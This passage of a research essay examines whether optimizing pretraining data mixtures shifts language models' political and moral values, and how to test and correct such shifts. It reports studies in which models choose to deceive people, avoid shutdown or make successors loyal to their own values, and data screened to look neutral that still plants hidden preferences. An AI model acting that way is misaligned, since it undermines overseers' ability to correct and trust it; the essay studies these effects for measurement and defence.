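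All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable to the government, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, the one trained on unscripted news called it a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no. Since the two kinds of news matched in topic and date, the difference in their effects must come from how the articles were written.

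Developers usually set mixture weights by topic or by broad source. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used web corpus shared long passages with state-scripted or state-curated news. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Lowering the weight of official sites would therefore miss most of them, and raising the share of Chinese text would bring in more.

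Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on new articles because training many models from scratch would take too much computing power. They call this an imperfect approximation of changing the mixture. It probably exaggerates the effect, because Llama 2's earlier training data included little Chinese text and the new articles came last.

### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training text, and varied only the material about AI systems. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed the documents that a list of blocked terms flagged as being about AI or sinister machines, 9.3% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents,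 such as news articles, lectures and science fiction. One model's invented documents show AI behaving badly, and the other's show it behaving well.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In a typical one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' specification or its own current values. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned. Other misaligned choices involve deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They wrote the invented documents to match one set of scenarios, drawn from articles, and wrote none to match another set, drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before post-training.

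| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of text, in the form of invented documents, caused a drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios. This is the most informative result because the documents didn't cover those scenarios.

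The model trained without AI-related text is more relevant to mixtures, although its effect is smaller. A solver that sets a topic's weight to zero also removes that topic and fills the gap with other text. Removing the AI-related text lowered the share of misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. However, part of the filter looked for unfavorable descriptions of machines, whereas a topic weight of zero would have removed favorable and unfavorable text alike.

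In the same experiment, adding the documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining improved the model's behavior but lowered its benchmark scores. The finished model's average on seven standard benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, with a drop from 66% to 55% on a test of common sense about physical objects. Tice and colleagues suggest that the scores may have fallen because other researchers had already tuned the ordinary text on several of the same benchmarks, so any untuned addition moves it away from the best mixture. A solver that optimized only for those scores would probably give such documents little or no weight. However, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

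### Text without visible opinions

All these experiments used text whose message a reader could recognize. Optimization mostly adds code, mathematics and science to a mixture, and a careful reader would find few opinions in them. This is somewhat reassuring, but text can also change a model's preferences without mentioning them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, trained existing assistants on examples that earlier researchers had designed to carry a hidden preference. People and language models had screened the examples and removed anything that pointed to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor a language model asked to judge the remaining examples flagged any of them. Training on 8,747 of these examples raised the rate at which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. The effects were hard to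 predict. Examples that should have made New York City more popular with the model instead cut how often it named the city from 75.8% to 3.4%.

Ordinary code also had an effect. After Qwen3 trained on secure, harmless programs, its rate of unsafe answers to hostile requests rose from 40.75% to 47.85%, slightly above the 45.40% measured after training on insecure programs. If code had the same effect in pretraining, solvers' large increases in the share of code would affect more than programming ability. But Wang and colleagues trained finished assistants briefly and only on these examples, which may have worn away earlier safety training that doesn't yet exist during pretraining. The results show that screening data for visible opinions isn't enough to rule out a shift in values, but they don't provide an estimate of how large a shift a mixture would cause.

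### What survives post-training

A shift in the pretrained model matters to users only if some of it remains after post-training. Tice and colleagues put their four models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI.

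The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was worse before post-training, but afterward it chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues mention that this may be because bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that was pretrained on more examples of it. Someone who measured only the pretrained models would have predicted the wrong order for these two. An effect on a small proxy model, which never goes through post-training, is therefore weak evidence about the finished assistant.

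Some later work finds that values from pretraining are hard to remove. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further training quickly erases behavior learned in post-training but leaves behavior learned in pretraining much more intact. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a large body of recent work in which adding synthetic text before post-training led to more robustly aligned models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers instilled values from the start of pretraining, finished post-training, and then trained the models on 60,000 educational chemistry texts. Every model's values weakened, but those that had the values from the start kept their lead. But resistance to prompts designed to break safety rules collapsed in all the models, and the early start gave no clear protection.

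Biases from pretraining can also enter post-training through the reward model, an existing language model that developers often adapt to score answers as people would. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Of the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models, an average of five concerned relationships, such as "love", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

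To trace the difference to the underlying language models, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to each word. If these are *p* and *q*, the word's score is

½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − *log p*)

The logarithms measure how much more likely the word is under Llama, and the factor in front keeps very rare words from dominating. A word that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48, while one that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores only 0.0002, although its probability grew a hundredfold. "Freedom" had the highest score among the words the two models share, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. These scores come from the finished assistants, but the versions that were only pretrained showed the same contrast between achievement and relationships.

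Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs or more. In a further test with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, 100,000 pairs were not enough. Since Llama and Gemma saw the same pairs, the gap came from some other difference between them. That could be the data mixture, but the models also differ in design, filtering and the post-training they had already received.

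The best evidence on the other side comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on example answers set the models' stances early, and the choice of examples mattered a great deal even when the pretrained model was the same. When they trained the smallest Llama model on real conversations between people and ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive one rose by 15 points.

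Bhatia and colleagues found that the next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed little, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the small effects to the data, since the better and worse answers in common collections tend to take the same stance. When they deliberately made pairs that disagreed, the models' stances shifted. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports a similar contrast in finished assistants trained further for particular tasks. Training on more example answers made the models' alignment drift steadily, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left it fairly stable. If the same holds in ordinary post-training, long stretches of mathematics and programming practice would probably neither add much to value tendencies from pretraining nor remove them.

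Bhatia and colleagues varied the post-training of identical pretrained models and left the role of pretraining to future work. Tice and colleagues varied pretraining and kept post-training the same. Both found large effects, and their results don't conflict because they varied different stages of training. An experiment that varied both stages would show which matters more for a given subject.

### How large a shift to expect

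The amount of text that mixture optimization shifts doesn't support the view that its effect on expressed values is small and that post-training swamps it. Olmix's mixtures change the shares of politics and code by at least five percentage points each, while Tice and colleagues got large effects by adding 1%. But Tice, Waight, Feng and their colleagues used text that pointed in one direction, whereas a solver that cuts politics removes both sides of most arguments. Traits can still hitchhike on the domains that gain weight, though they partly cancel out.

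Ceron and colleagues found that, among documents with a political leaning, 62% to 72% lean left in the four pretraining corpora. That range is only ten points, even though the corpora come from different teams and sources. Changing the weights within a single pool would probably move the balance by less, unless it replaced one kind of political writing with another, as the Olmix mixture with reused weights did when most of its political text came from PDFs. In Olmo 3's post-training data, they found that 82% to 86% of the leaning documents lean left. A change of a few points in the pretraining mixture would be hard to notice after post-training on that data, at least on left–right issues.

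Evidence on timing also supports the skeptic. When Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of the pretrained model's training, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added ten times as many throughout. Text seems to have more influence when it comes late in training, and example answers come later still.

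There are also good arguments that the shift is real but unmeasured. After post-training in English, Waight and colleagues' model still expressed its new outlook when questioned in Chinese. *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes from earlier research that safety training can work in conversations but fail elsewhere. In both cases, the influence of earlier training appears where post-training covered little. Immigration, abortion and climate policy are therefore poor places to look for an effect of the mixture, because example answers cover them and developers monitor them.

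A mixture can change more than a model's balance of opinion. A model trained on less political writing may also describe both sides less well. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the least text about AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, but much worse than the one given extra stories in which an AI often considered the wrong choice and rejected it. Knowing about a choice may help a model make it well. None of the political tests would detect a loss of such knowledge, because they measure which side a model takes and not how well it understands the other.

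On present evidence, benchmark-driven mixture weights alone are unlikely to cause a large shift in left–right stances. Smaller shifts are plausible in subjects that post-training rarely covers, such as how a model advises someone who is grieving or what it mentions first when asked about nuclear power, but nobody has compared the models on these subjects.

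## Testing a mixture for value shifts and correcting it

Someone approving a training mixture usually sees benchmark scores and perhaps the mixture weights. Neither shows whether the mixture changes how the model advises a grieving user or describes a strike. Testing for such changes takes far more computing than choosing the mixture did, but researchers have already built most of the tools needed.

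### The comparison

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat mixture weights like the treatment in a medical trial and the model's later performance as the outcome. The values the model expresses can be an outcome too. The effect of an optimized mixture is then the difference in outcome between the model it produces and the model the natural distribution would have produced.

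To measure a value shift, a developer needs to run the comparison of matched models that nobody has published yet, with two additions. For each mixture, she trains several models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting parameters and the order of the texts. She also questions every model before and after post-training to see whether post-training removes a difference or creates one.

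Tice and colleagues, whose matched models are the closest precedent, report that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter runs used about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processor-hours. Five runs on each of the two mixtures would use 200,000 processor-hours, roughly a sixth of the processor time for pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model. The developer can reuse the natural-distribution models to test another mixture, as long as the pool of text stays the same.

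### Why the proxies can't do this

The proxies that helped choose the mixture are unlikely to show whether it shifts a model's values. Chen and colleagues checked only whether their 30-million-parameter proxies rank mixtures by bits-per-byte as larger models do, and a model of that size can't discuss a policy or give advice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, left out models below about eight billion parameters because earlier work had found coherent preferences only in more capable ones.

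Small models also differ from one another for reasons unrelated to the mixture. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions became alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and only those of larger models slowly converged again. In *PolyPythias*, however, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that 45 new training runs, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, developed in highly consistent ways, apart from some outliers. One outlier has little effect in a swarm of 75 models, but it could decide a comparison between a handful.

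Full-size models are hard to question before post-training too. Ceron and colleagues found only weak stances in such models because the models follow instructions poorly. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight policy issues, and the pretrained versions of Falcon2 and Olmo 3 had none on two. A score near zero can mean a model is balanced or that it didn't understand the question. Tice and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in pretraining, so their models had already been trained on the format. A choice between two answers is therefore more reliable than an open question for the "before" measurement.

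Wang and colleagues propose a faster screen that needs no training. They run an existing model on the candidate texts, average its internal activations, and add a scaled copy of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. For Qwen3, this took at most about a quarter as long as fine-tuning. On the examples with hidden preferences, it correctly predicted a rise for Ronald Reagan, but to 22% instead of the actual 98%. It also predicted a rise for New York City, where training caused a steep fall. Wang and colleagues chose the scaling that gave the best result, which a developer can't do before knowing how training changes the model. Each of their datasets contained one kind of text, so the method is untested on mixtures. It might flag a mixture for closer study, but it can't show that a mixture won't shift a model's values.

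### What to ask the models

Policy statements are the most developed measure. Ceron and colleagues worded each statement in 72 ways, including negations and reversed forms, which expose a model that agrees with everything. They sampled each wording 30 times, collecting 2,160 answers per statement, or about 516,000 per model.

Moral dilemmas cover choices that no election questionnaire includes. Tice and colleagues posed each of their dilemmas in eight formats and in both answer orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first. The test also needs open questions on everyday subjects, with another model scoring the answers, because neither dilemmas nor questionnaires show how a model comforts someone or what it mentions first about nuclear power.

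Refusals of harmful requests are easy to score, but a short list of requests can miss small changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 35 harmful requests to test models before and after fine-tuning, and also tested whether they accept oversight and whether they seek more resources than a task needs. The smallest change that the 35 requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points.

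Kaplan's results also show how a real shift can go unnoticed. In a pilot covering seven kinds of behavior, two clearly shifted but the overall score did not move. An approver should therefore see results for each subject, but she should not rely on the largest one alone, because luck will have inflated it. One behavior dropped about 18 points in the pilot and 12 in a repeat with new questions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can hide a value shift. Kaplan trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two models' scores on the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 points, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30.4 points less often. Users and companies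 often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time, so the test should cover both settings.

The model that scores the answers matters less than one might expect. In Kaplan's test, it gave replies the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored them twice. It scores both groups of models, so its consistent mistakes mostly cancel out, unless the shift is entirely in something it can't recognize.

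The setting in which a question is asked can change a model's answer more than the question's wording does. Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices that five models made between pairs of options. They posed the questions directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities held, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Rankings of countries differed significantly between settings in 37% of 300 comparisons. When asked directly, all five models favored the countries of the Global North, broadly the wealthier ones, relative to their own averages.

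A test with only bare questions therefore samples one end of a model's range. A mixture that cuts social pages might change how a model writes a Reddit post without changing how it answers bare questions. The developer can check for this by asking the same questions in several settings and comparing the two groups in each setting.

### How many answers

Suppose that models trained on the natural distribution support a policy in about 50% of their answers, and the approver wants to notice a shift of four points. If each of two models gives *n* independent answers, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

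√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

Kaplan's rule is that a test detects a difference 80% of the time if the difference is 2.8 standard errors, when the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.04 gives

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8/0.04)² = 2,450

Detecting a two-point shift would take 9,800 answers per model. Detecting the four-point shift 90% of the time would take about 3,300. Rates near 0% or 100% vary less, so detecting the four-point shift takes only about 470 answers when the rate is around 95%.

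All these figures assume independent answers. A developer could reach 2,460 by asking 82 questions 30 times each, but a model that supports free childcare once will probably support it again. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* answers to it are worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.3, they are worth about three. The 2,460 answers then count as roughly 250, and the smallest shift the test can reliably detect rises from four points to about 12. Asking more often hardly helps, because no number of repeats is worth more than 1/*ρ*, or 3.3 answers. On the same assumption, Ceron and colleagues' 516,000 answers would be worth about 800. The example is not extreme. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation allows for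 repeated answers.

Asking both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, because it removes differences between questions that affect both models alike. Kaplan pairs the answers in this way and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, so that six paraphrases of one question don't count as six independent pieces of evidence. With 30 questions, the test could detect shifts of about 8 to 11 points in a Llama model. Detecting a 5-point shift would have taken 50 to 140 questions on the models with more variable answers. A developer should therefore write hundreds of different questions and repeat each one only a few times.

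### Why one model per mixture is not enough

Even with unlimited answers, the approver would learn only about the models that gave them. The approver wants to know about the mixture, and another model trained on it with a different seed might answer differently.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on identical instructions with three different random seeds varied more in their cognitive biases than in their exam scores. Some biases were nearly absent with one seed and much stronger with another, though averages over the seeds showed a clear pattern. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes, by contrast, agreed within the margin of error. Developers can't assume either result will hold for their own models, so they have to train several and measure the spread.

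Suppose support for a policy varies among models trained on the same mixture, with a standard deviation of two points. The table gives the smallest difference between mixtures that a test would detect 80% of the time.

| Models per mixture | 2,450 independent answers each | 24,500 independent answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 5.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |

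Collecting ten times as many answers barely reduces the detectable difference, while training five models per mixture instead of one cuts it by more than half. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the spread between models as known. A developer with a few models per mixture can only estimate it, and with one she can't estimate it at all. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, but a 25-point gap between finished models is hard to attribute to the seed. Choosing a mixture by benchmark scores probably has a much smaller effect, and a developer comparing a single pair of models could easily miss it or see an effect that isn't there.

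Before comparing mixtures, the developer can check how often the test finds a difference where none exists. Kaplan had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. On the self-interest questions, the comparison wrongly showed a difference for 2 of 40 models, about the number expected at a 5% error rate.

The approver also needs a rule for a result that shows no significant shift, since a weak test will usually miss a real one. Before the test, she can set the largest shift she would accept in either direction, then approve the mixture only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. If the measured shift is one point and its standard error is 1.4, the interval runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points. The mixture passes with a limit of four points and fails with a limit of three.

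### Changing the weights

If the test finds an unwelcome shift, the simplest correction is to pull the mixture more strongly toward the natural distribution. Olmix already has a penalty for this, and the strongest one that Chen and colleagues tried gave the best real scores. Increasing it requires no new proxies and no decision about which topics matter. In the example with code and stories, a penalty of 0.05 barely reduced the predicted gain over an even split, but a penalty of 0.2 lowers the share of code to 59% and loses almost half of that gain. The penalty also pulls back code and mathematics along with the topics that caused the shift.

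Floors and caps are more precise. A floor is a minimum share for a topic, and it fits into Olmix's calculation the same way as the existing caps on repetition. In the carbon tax example, cutting politics to 10% of the mixture raised the share of opinionated documents in favor of the tax from 52.6% to 56.4%. If the developer sets a floor of 20% for politics and takes the space equally from science and other text, the share in favor falls to 53.8%, and the number of documents that take a side rises from 110 to 164 per 1,000.

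Anyone can read such a rule and check that the developer followed it. But it controls only the amount of political text, not the views in it. The developer could fill a politics floor with web pages or academic papers, which may differ in outlook, so it may also need a floor for each source. The numbers are also arbitrary until somebody measures their effect on finished models.

### What happens when a domain counts

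Widening the benchmark suite addresses the cause of value shifts, because the solver optimizes only for what the suite measures. In the BETR experiments, optimizing for more varied suites also transferred better to other tests. But even if developers found suitable tests of fairness or advice, ten of them would make up only about a sixth of an average over some 60 tasks.

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) shows how strongly the choice of objective affects the mixture. The researchers divided Tulu 3, a collection of example answers for turning pretrained models into assistants, into six domains, one of them safety. Their formula for the loss on a domain counts the domain's own tokens and adds a smaller number for what the model learns from the other domains. They fitted the formula to small runs and solved for the weights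 with the lowest total loss, counting every domain equally. The table shows the result for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Domain | Original share | Optimized share | Score on a related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.42% | 19.26% | 47.7 → 53.8 |
| Knowledge | 5.77% | 16.92% | 75.4 → 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 57.77% | 12.81% | 86.1 → 80.4 |
| Code | 13.33% | 10.10% | 44.5 → 68.3 |
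| Following precise instructions | 2.05% | 15.63% | 65.3 → 51.2 |
| Safety | 4.65% | 25.25% | 47.4 → 52.7 |

Safety had been a small part of a collection dominated by mathematics. Once the safety loss counted as much as the mathematics loss, the solver gave safety the largest share of any domain. The safety score rose by 5.3 points, the mathematics score fell by 5.7, and the average over the six tests rose from 61.1 to 63.8. An equal split between the domains did nearly as well, averaging 63.6.

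Giving a type of data more weight didn't always improve the model's behavior. The share of precise instructions in the mixture rose more than sevenfold, yet the score for following them fell by 14 points. Li, Liu and Xing suggest that the model overfitted because they had to repeat a small set of examples many times. The safety score covers only toxic language and common falsehoods, so it doesn't measure even-handedness, for example. Optimizing for an objective can shift the mixture toward a domain, but the result depends on the available text and on whether the test measures what the developer cares about.

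The same formula allows a multiplier for each domain, so a developer could count safety twice. In a total, however, a large enough gain in mathematics can still pay for a loss in safety. A constraint rules that out. If *V*(*h*) is the rate at which models trained on mixture *h* give some answer, and *q* is the natural distribution, the developer minimizes the average predicted bits-per-byte subject to

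|*V*(*h*) − *V*(*q*)| ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is the largest shift the approver accepts. No gain in the scores can then buy a larger shift.

*V*(*h*) is hard to predict for mixtures that nobody has trained on. Fitting a law to it would take a swarm of models, each large enough to give stable answers. With 24 domains, 75 runs of the size that Tice and colleagues used would take 1.5 million processor hours, more than it took to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Instead, a developer can apply the constraint as a final check. If the optimized mixture fails, she trains a few more models on a mixture halfway between it and the natural distribution and tests those.

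### Repair in post-training

Correcting the finished model takes far less compute than pretraining it again. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained eleven copies of a Llama model on example answers to survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently, varying each party's share of the examples. The copies' answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic.

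A second round of training on a roughly even mixture of example answers brought all eleven models back to the middle. Training on pairs of better and worse answers worked less well. A balanced set of pairs left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance.

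The example answers used for repair also have to be balanced exactly, because the models exaggerated any imbalance when they answered without reasoning first. Repair worked on questions the developers had included, but shifted opinions less on other questions. Further training can also undo it. Liu and colleagues trained some models further on opposing answers. After three stages of post-training, models that had moved from Republican to Democratic answers switched 83% of those answers back, compared with 28% for models that had been Democratic throughout. All these leanings came from post-training, so one that came from the pretraining mixture might behave differently.

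Repair data written by another model can pass on that model's values. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer pronoun puzzles, exam questions and mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the partisan leaning, although the data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer should therefore test the model that writes the repair data before training on its answers.

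She can also intervene between pretraining and post-training. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI late worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and lowered the average on seven benchmarks by two points instead of four. The late addition still cut the score on general exam questions from 53% to 47%.

### Who chooses the values

Every correction except the plain penalty requires someone to decide which shifts are unwelcome. The plain penalty leaves that decision to the people who wrote the web's text. Kaplan avoids the hardest cases by using only questions on which all reasonable reviewers would agree about the acceptable answer. That works for refusing to help with a crime, but not for taxes, religion or how blunt to be with a friend. Liu and colleagues aim for equal agreement with two groups, which requires choosing the groups and leaves out everyone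 who belongs to neither.

Ceron and colleagues doubt that real neutrality is possible, because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. They ask developers to document what the training data contains, so that others can trace a model's behavior to it. Tice and colleagues call the choice of values an important open problem but do not try to solve it.

Building a benchmark suite settles questions about a model's values by accident. When a fairness test is added to the average, a few people write the right answers and set the test's weight, and the solver applies their judgment to trillions of tokens. Using values as limits instead of including them in the score makes that judgment easier to see, because the approver has to state how much change she would accept and from what starting point. She can publish those numbers with the mixture weights so that people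 who will use the model can object before the long run starts.
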